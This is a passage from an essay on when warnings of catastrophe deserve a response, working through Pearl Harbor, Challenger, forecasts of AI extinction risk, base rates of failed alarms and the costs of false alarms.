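The analyst begins with the likely targets. Blum and Paté-Cornell used military documents of the time to estimate an 85.5% chance that the carriers would target Manila Bay and a 9.5% chance that they would target Oahu, where Pearl Harbor is. The remaining 5% covered four other places. The analyst then estimates how the carriers might move across a map of the Pacific in each half-day, depending on their target and how urgent their orders are.

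The analyst's only new evidence is silence from the carriers, which US listening stations last picked up on 26 November. Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that a working station had an 80% chance of hearing nothing in any half-day if the carriers were in home waters or far out in the ocean, and a 50% chance if they were close to a target. Silence was therefore 1.6 times as likely with the carriers far out at sea as with them near Manila. One silent half-day would change her estimates little, but after several she would think an attack on Manila less likely and one on Oahu more likely.

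Actual naval intelligence officers took the silence to mean that the carriers were still in port. Some of their reports read "Nothing to indicate Fleet out of home waters". Blum and Paté-Cornell think this may have meant only that the writers did not know where the fleet was. A commander could easily have read it as reassurance.

They set the loss from a surprise attack on Oahu at 1 and the cost of an alert there at 0.00001. They put the loss at no more than 0.1 for any other target. Leaving timing aside, these figures justify an alert on Oahu once the probability of an attack there reaches 1 in 100,000. But an alert could come too late, because the fleet needed two days' notice, or too early, because the US wanted to delay any confrontation while it built up its forces.

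With these numbers, the analyst should have issued an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack. The estimated chance of an attack there within a week was then too small to show on the graph. Even on 6 December it was only 2.5%, and Manila was still a much more likely target, so an analyst who reported only the most likely outcome would never have mentioned Pearl Harbor.

The case illustrates the method but is weaker evidence that it would have saved the fleet. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of what commanders thought the costs were, and admit that their figures rest on their own "sense of history". They also knew where the attack had come. The date of the alert depends heavily on the assumed costs, especially the loss from an attack. If putting the fleet on alert had cost 1% of that loss instead of 0.001%, a simple threshold for acting would have been a 1% chance of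 attack. Their estimate for 5 December was a 0.5% chance of an attack within four days, which is below that threshold.

They also assumed that Japan would attack somewhere eventually, so an alert in their model can be premature but never false. The model therefore doesn't cover a commander who receives alerts year after year about attacks that never come. But it does show that a less likely danger sometimes deserves the warning more than a likelier one.

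### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Price (2024) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that public debate about risk often ignores this reasoning. His principle is that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He offers the title as a slogan for this principle, hoping it will come to mind as readily as "correlation is not causation".

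Price draws on an argument by the philosopher Heather Douglas, who wrote in 2007 that people hold each other responsible for considering the consequences of being wrong. Two decisions with the same error rates can call for different standards if their errors do different amounts of harm. Emergency rooms accept a great many false positives to reduce the risk of sending someone home with a heart attack, and criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free to reduce the risk of convicting the innocent. Douglas considered whether scientists should be exempt from this responsibility and concluded that they should not.

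Price concludes that the burden of proof should be unequal when one error is worse than the other. The burden can fall on those who want to act or on those who don't. A juror who thinks convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one should convict only if she is more than 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%, sure of guilt. A doctor who thinks missing a heart attack is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary test should test if the chance of a heart attack is above 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. With warnings of catastrophe, Price thinks the burden falls on the people who want to dismiss them.

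His main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had affected the O-rings, rubbery seals in the booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had warned his managers in a memo about six months earlier that people could die. The day before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, he and fellow engineers argued for hours that launching was too dangerous.

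Thiokol's managers agreed at first and recommended a delay. But NASA officials objected, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers. Price also cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the disaster. NASA's management told the commission that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle on each launch, while the engineers Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100.

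Those two figures could lead to different decisions. If a delay were a thousandth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew, a 1 in 100 risk of that loss would justify waiting, but a 1 in 100,000 risk would not. However, both figures were for launches in general, and the engineers were warning about one launch on an unusually cold morning. A manager who applied the dismissal rule because previous shuttles had come back safely would have ignored the cold, which made this warning different.

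Price wrote his essay in response to a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and concentrate on the harms AI was already doing. He argues that *Nature* couldn't have had the expertise to rule out the warnings, since leading researchers in the field had raised them, and that dismissing them with so little support was close to reckless. He doesn't claim the warnings are true, and he accepts that experts disagree, but he thinks an expert should ask how likely she is to be wrong before she dismisses the danger.

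That advice matters more than it may seem to. Suppose an expert is 99% sure of an argument that the danger is zero, but would put the danger at 5% if the argument were wrong. Her overall estimate should be 1% of 5%, or 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times a threshold of 1 in 100,000.

Price does less to show where the threshold for acting should be. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very rough upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. This leaves out *C* and *e*. Whether a danger of 1 in 10 million justifies a response also depends on what the response would cost and whether it would work. *Nature*'s complaint was partly about *C*, because attention given to a distant danger is taken from present ones. Price replies that people can study both and that the two are connected, though he grants that time and money are limited.

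He also considers the objection that his principle could forbid almost anything if someone claims that the possible disaster is big enough. He thinks this worry is reasonable but not relevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. The worry becomes serious when *L* has no upper limit, because then no probability above zero is low enough to ignore.

### A low bar for looking and a higher one for acting

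Price mostly asks people to take warnings seriously and monitor them, which takes little effort. His principle supports that much more strongly than it supports any particular response. In the example of the 1,000 warnings, if a miss costs 500 times as much as a response, a warning justifies a response only if its chance of being true is at least 1 in 500. An unexamined warning has a 1 in 1,000 chance, so it isn't worth responding to. But examining it is worth up to about a third of the cost of a response, because the examination might raise that chance to 1 in 63.

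Examining a warning is worthwhile only if some possible finding would change what a person does. If no finding could raise the warning above the threshold for any response, examining it is a waste of time, however terrible the catastrophe. A defender of the dismissal rule who wants to answer Price should argue that no finding could do so, rather than point to the number of past warnings that were false.

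Responses also differ in cost. Suppose the queen's adviser reports odd lava, and about one such report in 100 is followed by an eruption. An eruption would cause a loss of 1,000,000 if she did nothing. She has three other options, and *e* is the share of that loss each would prevent.

| Response | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Threshold compared with doing nothing | Average total cost if the danger is 1% |
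|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0% | | 10,000 |
| Get the boats ready | 100 | 50% | 0.02% | **5,100** |
| Evacuate for a month | 5,000 | 90% | about 0.56% | 6,000 |
| Abandon the island for good | 200,000 | 100% | 20% | 200,000 |

If the probability of catastrophe is 1%, the best option is to get the boats ready, followed by evacuating for a month, doing nothing, and abandoning the island. Getting the boats ready prevents half the loss. Evacuating costs 4,900 more and prevents a further 40% of the loss, so it is the better choice only when the probability is above about 1.2%.

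An expensive response can therefore be better than doing nothing and still be the wrong choice. In 2023, many researchers called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Even if a warning of AI catastrophe deserves study, it may not justify such a pause, and the cost of a pause wouldn't be a reason to refuse to study the warning.

### When forecasters disagree about the probability

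People can disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe and still agree on what to do if their estimates are on the same side of the threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates that show how this might work. From June to October 2022, it ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts estimated various risks to humanity, argued about them in teams and tried to change each other's minds. Ezra Karger, Tetlock and three colleagues published the results in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025.

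According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for being persuasive. In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI. In a post written with the institute, Rose Hadshar reports that the median forecast for extinction caused by AI was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The tournament defined such an extinction as one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

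A response that would certainly prevent extinction, at a thousandth of the cost of extinction, has a threshold of 0.1%, and both groups should favour it. If it cost a tenth as much as extinction, the threshold would be 10%, and both should oppose it. Which group is right matters only for responses with thresholds between 0.38% and 3%.

The forecasters' own choices fit this pattern. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI only when dividing $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending anything on such risks. These answers show that a sceptic about the probability can agree with a worried expert about where to spend the next dollar. They don't quite show that both groups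 thought the money well spent, because the questions told them to spend it.

Other estimates are too far apart for a threshold to help much in deciding when to act. The experts' median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.02%, 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001%. The Forecasting Research Institute later studied 22 people it had chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Many expensive responses would be worth taking at 20% but not at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. They were much closer on whether AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years, with the worried group at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

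Estimates of small probabilities can also depend on the answer format. A reader commenting on the 2022 tournament's announcement pointed to a survey in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team and that he expected it to be smaller among the tournament's forecasters. No one in the exchange mentioned a test of this. A millionfold difference could move an estimate across almost any threshold for acting.

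The Forecasting Research Institute has published newer figures for a slightly different event, a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports the institute's survey from May and June, gives the median expert's estimate for 2100 as 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In 2022 the median was 12% for AI experts and about 2% for superforecasters. Those forecasts came from a different panel and didn't depend on a scenario, so the figures don't show whether experts have become more or less worried.

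For responses where the disagreement does matter, it would help to know which group has been more accurate. The first 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on them. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a formula that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how large a risk people saw by 2100, so it helps little in choosing between 0.38% and 3%.

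## What a record of failed warnings shows

If the records of individual forecasters can't settle how likely a catastrophe is, the record of past warnings might. People have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, and Ryan Briggs, a social scientist, has used this history to cast doubt on warnings about AI. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post from the blog Cold Button Issues, summarises his case that many people have forecast a total upheaval of the world, or its end at the hands of gods, and that as far as anyone knows they were all wrong. In a comment on the post, Briggs added that warnings about AI look to him very much like messianic prophecies without the religion.

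The argument from failed warnings is better than its opponents often allow. Most people who hear a warning can't judge the details, so the share of similar warnings that came true may be the best information they have. Many people who issued failed warnings also had reasons and believed their case was unlike earlier ones, just as people who say "this time is different" do now. Frightening claims also spread easily whether or not they are true, so even a safe world would produce many of them. *Memetic Judo #1*, a blog post written to help people answer the argument, accepts that it is valid and objects only that it is weak. Its strength depends first on how many warnings have failed.

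### What a run of failures can rule out

Suppose a share *p* of all warnings is true, and *n* warnings have come due and proved false. If the warnings are comparable and independent of each other, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the base rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3 ÷ *n*.

After 300 failed warnings and no true ones, the 95% upper bound on the base rate of true warnings is about 1%. If one warning in 100 were true, a run of 300 false ones would still happen about one time in 20, so the run alone isn't enough evidence to rule out that rate with confidence.

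The bound is cautious, well above the best guess. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff's collection of base rates for the risk from superhuman AI, uses the formula 1 ÷ (2*n* + 2) for the best guess. The formula comes from the Jeffreys prior, a standard assumption that favours neither answer before any evidence arrives.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
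| 10 | 26% | 4.5% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1.6% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.17% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.017% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 6 million |

Whether a record of failed warnings justifies dismissing new ones depends on how likely a catastrophe must be to warrant a response. If that threshold is 10%, about 30 failures are enough. If it is one in a million, the upper bound on the chance of catastrophe doesn't fall that low until about three million warnings have failed, which would take about 8,200 years at one warning a day. Even the best estimate doesn't fall that low until about 500,000 have failed.

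The number of independent failures is usually smaller than the number of failed warnings. A preacher who postpones the end of the world 300 times has mostly repeated one mistake. If 300 failed warnings rest on only 30 different arguments, and warnings that share an argument are right or wrong together, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that a warning is right is 9.5%, compared with 1% if all 300 were independent. A warning also can't count as a failure until its date has passed.

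### When theory can justify a lower figure

A theory can justify a probability far below what the record of warnings supports, if it has strong evidence of its own and clearly applies to the case. For example, people can dismiss a perpetual-motion machine without counting millions of failures, because it would violate the conservation of energy, which physicists have tested in many other ways.

Direct observation can do the same. By the philosopher Toby Ord's figures, which Freitas-Groff cites, an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across is about a hundredth as likely to hit the Earth this century as in an average century, because astronomers have found almost all asteroids of that size and worked out where they are going.

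Some hazards are also much older than the warnings about them. If humans have survived asteroids and supervolcanoes for 300,000 years, the same bound puts the chance of extinction from all such natural causes at no more than about 1 in 100,000 a year. That history can't bound the risk from a new hazard, such as an engineered virus.

Price's advice to ask how likely one is to be wrong applies to theories too. If a sceptic would put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% without her theory, she must be more than 99.99% sure of the theory to lower her estimate below one in a million. Physicists can be that sure about the conservation of energy, but it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure about how a new technology will affect society.

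### Which warnings count as comparable

A new warning usually belongs to several reference classes at once, and their records differ enormously.

Religious prophecies of the end of the world have the worst record. Preachers have set dozens of dates for the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take believers to heaven, and each has passed without it. A commenter on *Memetic Judo #1* thought technological warnings should be judged separately, because they don't depend on mysterious texts or private revelations and anyone can examine the evidence.

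Forecasts of mass death have a mixed record. Some experts in the 1960s expected worldwide famines that didn't arrive, but Alexander counts the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS among the disasters that people correctly foresaw. Disasters that nobody predicted, such as the smallpox epidemics in the Americas after Columbus, don't affect the share of warnings that come true.

Moral panics are harder to score. Parents were wrong to fear that the game Dungeons & Dragons would turn their children into satanists, but people who feared that books, and later phones, would weaken the habit of memorising may well have been right. Whether that was a disaster depends on how much someone values knowing things by heart.

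Technical warnings that name a mechanism seem to do much better. In a contribution to *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo considered only doomsday warnings that many relevant experts had supported, and came up with four. He scored the Malthusian fear of overpopulation as false, and the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war as real dangers that people have so far averted or reduced. Petillo wrote the list from memory and admits that his scoring is subjective, so three out of four isn't a serious estimate. Still, a class of warnings with that record would support a very different verdict from a class that includes predictions of the Rapture.

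A narrow class like Petillo's is more comparable to a new warning, but it has few members. Even if all four of his warnings had failed, the upper bound on the base rate would be 53%. A follower of the dismissal rule must therefore choose between a large class whose members have little in common with the new warning and a small one that provides very little evidence.

Freitas-Groff calculated how much the choice of reference class affects the estimated chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction. Most of his classes contain events or products rather than warnings. The table gives his weighted averages for the first 50 years after such an AI appears.

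| Reference class | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | 2.3% |
| Earlier inventions that might have seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| Species wiped out by a newly arrived, more capable species | 6.7% |

He combined the classes in various ways and got probabilities of extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with the highest more than 1,000 times the lowest.

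Even within one class, the estimated rate depends on how the researcher counts cases. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them. No other great ape has done anything like this, so averaging over the eight great ape species gives about 6%, and averaging over the 450 or so primate species gives 0.1%. Similarly, Freitas-Groff's best guess for the chance of extinction within ten years of a new threatening invention is 4.5% if he sorts past ones into about ten categories, but 0.5% if he counts about 90 separate inventions.

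Critics call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps citing the class it prefers. Freitas-Groff accepts that his exercise is rough and full of judgment calls, but he thinks it is useful to see which classes lead to high or low estimates. Someone who wants a very low estimate of AI risk has to rely on classes such as asteroids and supernovas. He suspects these give too low an answer, since an AI, unlike an asteroid, could pursue a goal. Unlike someone who follows the dismissal rule, he wants reference classes to start a discussion rather than end it.

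### The argument from coffee

Some people cite a single failed scare rather than a class of them. In 2024 Alexander wrote about a Twitter thread in which someone argued that AI would be safe because people had once worried about coffee and it had turned out to be safe. He had heard so many similar arguments, often from people he respected, that he tried to work out what they could mean.

People who cite failed warnings may mean only that a warning can be false, which is true and which hardly anyone disputes. If they mean that new technologies generally turn out fine, overpopulation and global cooling are poor examples, because they aren't technologies. If they mean that predictions of catastrophe are always wrong, coffee is a poor example, because the warnings about it didn't predict catastrophe.

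Alexander also considered a more charitable reading, in which the coffee example reminds the listener of marijuana, violent video games and other things people have panicked about. But a different example would remind them of tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin, which people worried about too little. For the argument to work, the person making it would have to show that panics are more common than neglected dangers. Alexander described this task as somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle".

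Finally, he suggested that the example might be one piece of evidence to weigh along with others. Whether it is depends on how someone chose it. Suppose a listener can't decide whether 1% or 50% of scares are true. If she draws a scare at random and it proves false, that result is about twice as likely if the share is 1% as if it is 50%. Five such draws in a row would favour the lower figure by about 30 to 1. But a person who goes looking for failed scares will find them in either case, so even five examples chosen that way should barely change her mind.

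Alexander admitted that his own side argues the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about advanced AI, tells a story about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the prospect of nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Alexander had liked this story as a caution against declaring superintelligent AI impossible, but on reflection he couldn't say why one mistaken denial was better evidence than one mistaken fear. He asked readers to tell him if they caught him arguing this way again.

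Coffee may not be a good example of a failed scare. According to the thread, kings and queens had feared that coffee houses would lead to revolution. Alexander noted that people who met in coffee houses later helped bring about the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution.

### Systematic counts

A fairer method is to collect warnings by a fixed rule and then check how many were true. Researchers who have tried it got very different results.

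*The Global Warming Alarm* describes how Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, searched the literature and asked experts for past alarms that resembled the one about global warming. They found 71 and kept the 26 that predicted human catastrophe from people's effects on the environment, had the support of experts, politicians and the media, and came with calls for strong action. They judged that none of these forecasts was accurate. A Washington Times article about the project (2013) gives a 1960s alarm about famine and a 1970s alarm about global cooling as examples.

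Taken at face value, 26 failures put an upper bound of about 11% on the share of such warnings that prove right, which would leave many responses worth considering. There is also reason to doubt the record itself. *Research on forecasting for the manmade global warming alarm* (2011) explains that the researchers turned to historical analogies after concluding that the alarm came from an "anti-scientific political movement", so people who had already made up their minds were choosing and scoring the cases. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), liked the general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed".

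The sociologist Allan Mazur studied 31 public warnings about the health risks of technology from 1948 to 1971. He chose them from a list Edward Lawless published in 1977, because scientists had since had decades to find out which were true. He judged 18 of them (58%) valid and 13 mistaken. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, adds that the true warnings usually looked different from the start. They more often came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government agent or a campaign group, and more often appeared when other health scares weren't in the news. The amount of media hype was unrelated to whether a warning was true.

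Those clues would have failed for one of the most famous cases, Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring*. Carson was a writer without a post at a research institution, and her book followed well-publicised scares over cranberries and thalidomide. Mazur's base rate is also limited, because Lawless's team chose their cases from more than 200 episodes without strict criteria, and only from those that had alarmed part of the public. The warnings were about health hazards, so they can't show how often warnings of civilisational collapse are true.

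*Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes by the European Environment Agency, is the most ambitious count. The first volume, from 2001, contained 14 case studies of dangers, such as asbestos, that people had spotted early but done too little about. The selection can fairly be criticized, since anyone could compile a book of such cases. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precautions, but received none they thought suitable.

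*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's contribution to the second volume, lists 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They found the cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, though most came from a handful of works. They then checked each case against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, or by national agencies and journals if there were no international reviews. They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if regulators had acted against a suspected danger and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the danger wasn't real.

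Only four of the 88 qualified:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to return and do as much damage as the year before.
- In 1976 the US government began vaccinating the whole population against a swine flu that never spread.
- In 1977 US authorities required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin.
- For years US regulators held back from approving irradiated food.

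About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. For example, a US government programme found that acid rain, which some authors had dismissed as harmless, had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests. The evidence on another third, including the effects of long-term mobile phone use, was still unsettled. The rest were mostly alarms that regulators had never acted on, risks that critics had defined too narrowly, and cases in which removing one risk would have created another.

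Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had published the count earlier, in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007) replied sharply in *Regulatory False Positives*, praising the idea of the study but arguing that its criteria could label a risk "real" when nobody had shown any harm. For example, Cox said the study treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and some disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Cox thought this might be why the researchers found so few false positives. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

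The study can't provide a base rate. It measures how often an accusation of needless regulation holds up, and it counts every unsettled case against the accuser. It also leaves out false warnings that regulators ignored, such as the claims that coffee causes pancreatic cancer and that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. A defender of the dismissal rule would want to count those cases, because the regulators were right to reject the warnings.

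The real risks on the list are more informative, because critics of regulation had offered these cases as clear examples of false alarms. If Hansen and Tickner are even roughly right, many of them were not, and other lists of famous false alarms probably also include some warnings that were correct.

### Disasters that people prevented

A warning is true if the catastrophe would have happened without a response. When people heed a true warning and the response works, the catastrophe doesn't happen, just as it doesn't after a false warning. Onlookers who judge by the outcome will count both as false alarms.

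The year-2000 computer bug is the standard example. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. People feared that banks, hospitals and power grids would fail. Governments and companies spent billions on repairs, the date passed with little trouble, and many people now remember the episode as a panic. While looking for needless precautions, the European Environment Agency considered the bug as a possible case for later study, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

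There is good evidence that the Y2K bug was real. Engineers could set a computer's clock to one minute before midnight on 31 December 1999 and watch what broke. Programmers had been making repairs for years before the public took notice, and a United Nations centre tracked each country's progress. The United States and Russia worked together to make sure a glitch in their early-warning systems didn't start a nuclear war.

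Sceptics answer that a smaller Y2K repair effort might have been enough, because countries that did much less seem to have come through almost as well. But those countries may have spent less because they had less to fix. Some had few computers, others had bought theirs too recently to have the problem, and many used Western software that had already been repaired. So the comparison doesn't settle how much damage the repairs prevented. Neither do the tests that set computer clocks forward, because they could show that a payroll program would fail but not that society would break down.

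The swine flu case is much clearer. About 40 million Americans received the vaccine, but the virus didn't reappear anywhere in the world that winter, even in places the American campaign never reached, so the vaccine can't have been the reason. Without a comparison like this, or a direct test of the mechanism, anyone can claim to have prevented a disaster that was never going to happen.

Prevention also complicates Green and Armstrong's count, because a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts isn't refuted when somebody acts and the harm doesn't occur. They report that governments imposed regulations in 23 of the 26 cases. If only the other three alarms count as clear failures, the upper bound on the base rate rises from 11% to 63%. That is surely too generous to the people who raised the alarms, since some of the regulations probably made no difference.

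### Extinctions leave no one to record them

If a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record that it had. The researchers Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this makes people underestimate such dangers, and called the effect the "anthropic shadow".

If giant asteroids struck half of 1,000 inhabited planets, and life survived on only one in ten of the planets struck, 550 planets would still have inhabitants, and 50 of those would have been struck. About 9% of the surviving populations would find a giant impact in their history, although the chance of one was 50%. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* concludes that people notice a doomsday preacher's mistake only when they survive, so the preachers could be better at predicting disaster than they look.

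A commenter named Toby accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. He compared the situation to flipping a biased coin hundreds of times, where if it ever comes up heads, someone may paint your blue tile red. People whose tiles are still blue will, on average, have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias would suggest. Yet each of them should still estimate the bias just by counting heads, because a blue tile is more likely when the coin rarely lands heads, and the two effects cancel out. He couldn't see why being alive should be different from having a blue tile.

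The blogger replied that a person flipping the coin could have seen a tile of either colour, while nobody can observe their own extinction. He asked Toby to imagine an assassin who kills everyone about to get too many heads. Toby agreed that the cases differ but still didn't see why the difference should change the estimate, and the discussion ended there.

The disagreement was about whether a person may count her own existence as evidence. If she may, a history without extinctions supports the usual bound of 3 ÷ *n*, because her survival is more likely in a safe world than in a dangerous one. If she has to take her existence for granted, she would have found no human extinctions in her past however dangerous the world was, so she can learn nothing about that danger from the record.

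Even the second view only removes one reason to doubt a warning. Theory and other evidence must still establish how likely the catastrophe is. Near misses are part of that evidence because they leave survivors. Another commenter pointed out that scientists know of few, if any, occasions when an asteroid or supervolcano almost wiped out humanity, which would be odd if such disasters were common. The shadow hardly affects warnings of famines, crashes or ordinary epidemics, because many people survive and can check whether those warnings were right.

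### Have people worried about AI cried wolf?

Opponents of AI warnings use the record in two ways. At a *New York Times* conference in late 2024, the investor Sarah Guo said that everything from trains to electricity "was considered the end of the world at some point". Kevin Roose, the journalist who chaired the discussion, described the narrower problem that people were starting to discount the predictions as companies kept releasing AI systems and the world did not end.

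Guo's history is doubtful. Victorian doctors wondered whether the jolting of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead wires after one killed a lineman in full view of the street in 1889. But these were fears of local harm, and the fear of the wires was reasonable. There doesn't seem to have been any serious argument that trains or electricity would wipe out humanity. These fears belong with Mazur's health scares, where true warnings were common.

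Roose's charge would be stronger if critics could list AI catastrophes that prominent people had predicted for dates now past. Defenders of the warnings say they have asked critics for such predictions and received almost none. The 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause set no date for a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can say before 2043 that he was wrong. OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-2 model in 2019 because it feared misinformation and similar misuse, not extinction.

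The defenders concede some mistakes. Some proposals would have applied strict rules to models no more powerful than ones already in public use, which made the danger sound closer than it was. Warnings without a date are also hard to test, because they have no deadline to miss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, has repeatedly refused to give a date. At least one defender says it will be fair to accuse people worried about AI of crying wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity has appeared by about 2035.

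The harmless release of an AI model refutes a warning that this particular model would cause a catastrophe. It is much weaker evidence against a warning about far more capable systems, just as a hundred cyclists crossing a bridge safely doesn't show that it will hold a lorry. Whether the public will still listen to warnings after so many uneventful releases is a separate question.

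## What false alarms cost

The comparison of 1,000 warnings counted each response as a loss of one unit. A defender of the dismissal rule can object that this is too low, because a false alarm also takes attention from other dangers and may make people doubt the next warning. If each response were a loss of five units, the miss size below which dismissing every warning leads to a smaller total loss than screening would rise from 63 units to about 317.

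### The response itself

Alexander also tells a story about a weatherman in a port town who always says no hurricane is coming. Merchants love him because he never makes them cancel a voyage. When a hurricane sinks the ships and kills many people, the town's merchants, journalists and politicians defend him, and he keeps his post.

Mowshowitz thinks the townspeople's loyalty suggests that the weatherman may have done the town a favour. If he makes one forecast a week and is right 99.9% of the time, a hurricane comes about once in 20 years. Mowshowitz guesses that when other forecasters raise the alarm, the chance of a hurricane is still only 2%. Ships would then have to stay in port 50 times to avoid one hurricane, which is worthwhile only if a hurricane does more than 50 times as much harm as a cancelled voyage. If the chance were 20%, they would have to stay in port only five times, and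 Mowshowitz agrees that the town should then have fired the weatherman. The townspeople's loyalty doesn't settle which figure is right, because the sailors who drowned had no say in whether to keep him.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter estimated in 2013 that sheltering from tornadoes costs Americans $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion a year in lost work and leisure. About three in four US tornado warnings are false, so false alarms probably account for $1 billion to $2 billion of that. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) cites an American valuation of $12.5 million for each life lost. At that value, sheltering would have to save roughly 100 to 200 lives a year to justify its total cost, leaving injuries aside.

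Ardid and colleagues found that false alarms about volcanic eruptions were usually worth the cost. For Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, they priced a false alarm at $500,000. They assumed that one missed eruption in five would cause a loss of $20 million, so an average miss cost as much as eight false alarms. They ran a forecasting model on old seismic data and found that it would have cut total costs by 36%. At Ontake in Japan, where 63 people died in 2014, the model would have cut losses by about 90% despite 40 false alarms, partly because a false alarm there closes only the summit and some trails.

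The Ontake test included only one eruption. It also assumed that hikers would still obey the forty-first alarm.

### Attention taken from other dangers

False alarms can cause misses when there isn't enough time or money to respond to every credible warning. Suppose a city can respond to only ten of every 1,000 warnings, and chooses at random among those that pass its screening test. With the medium cutoff used earlier, about 51 warnings pass. The one true warning has an 80% chance of passing, but only about a 16% chance of getting a response. With the strict cutoff, its chance of passing falls to 56%, but its chance of getting a response rises to 53% because only about 11 warnings pass.

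A city in this position should therefore be much stricter about which warnings it acts on than the cost of a single response would suggest. It still has no reason to dismiss every warning, because that would leave all ten responses unused.

Avoiding a real danger can also expose people to another that they are paying less attention to. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. Gigerenzer later estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads as a result, far more than had been aboard the four planes.

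### Loss of trust in later warnings

In Aesop's fable, a boy shouts "Wolf!" as a joke so often that nobody comes when a wolf appears. *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness* describes a similar effect in magpies. Researchers played eight alarm calls to magpies in Western Australia. When no snake was visible, the share of time the birds spent on the lookout fell from 59% after the first call to 9% after the last. When a snake was visible, it fell only from 72% to 56%.

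The evidence on people is less clear, and much of it concerns tornadoes. Meteorologists use the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows, rather than the false-alarm rate used so far. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, where the ratio had been one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between places), tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more.

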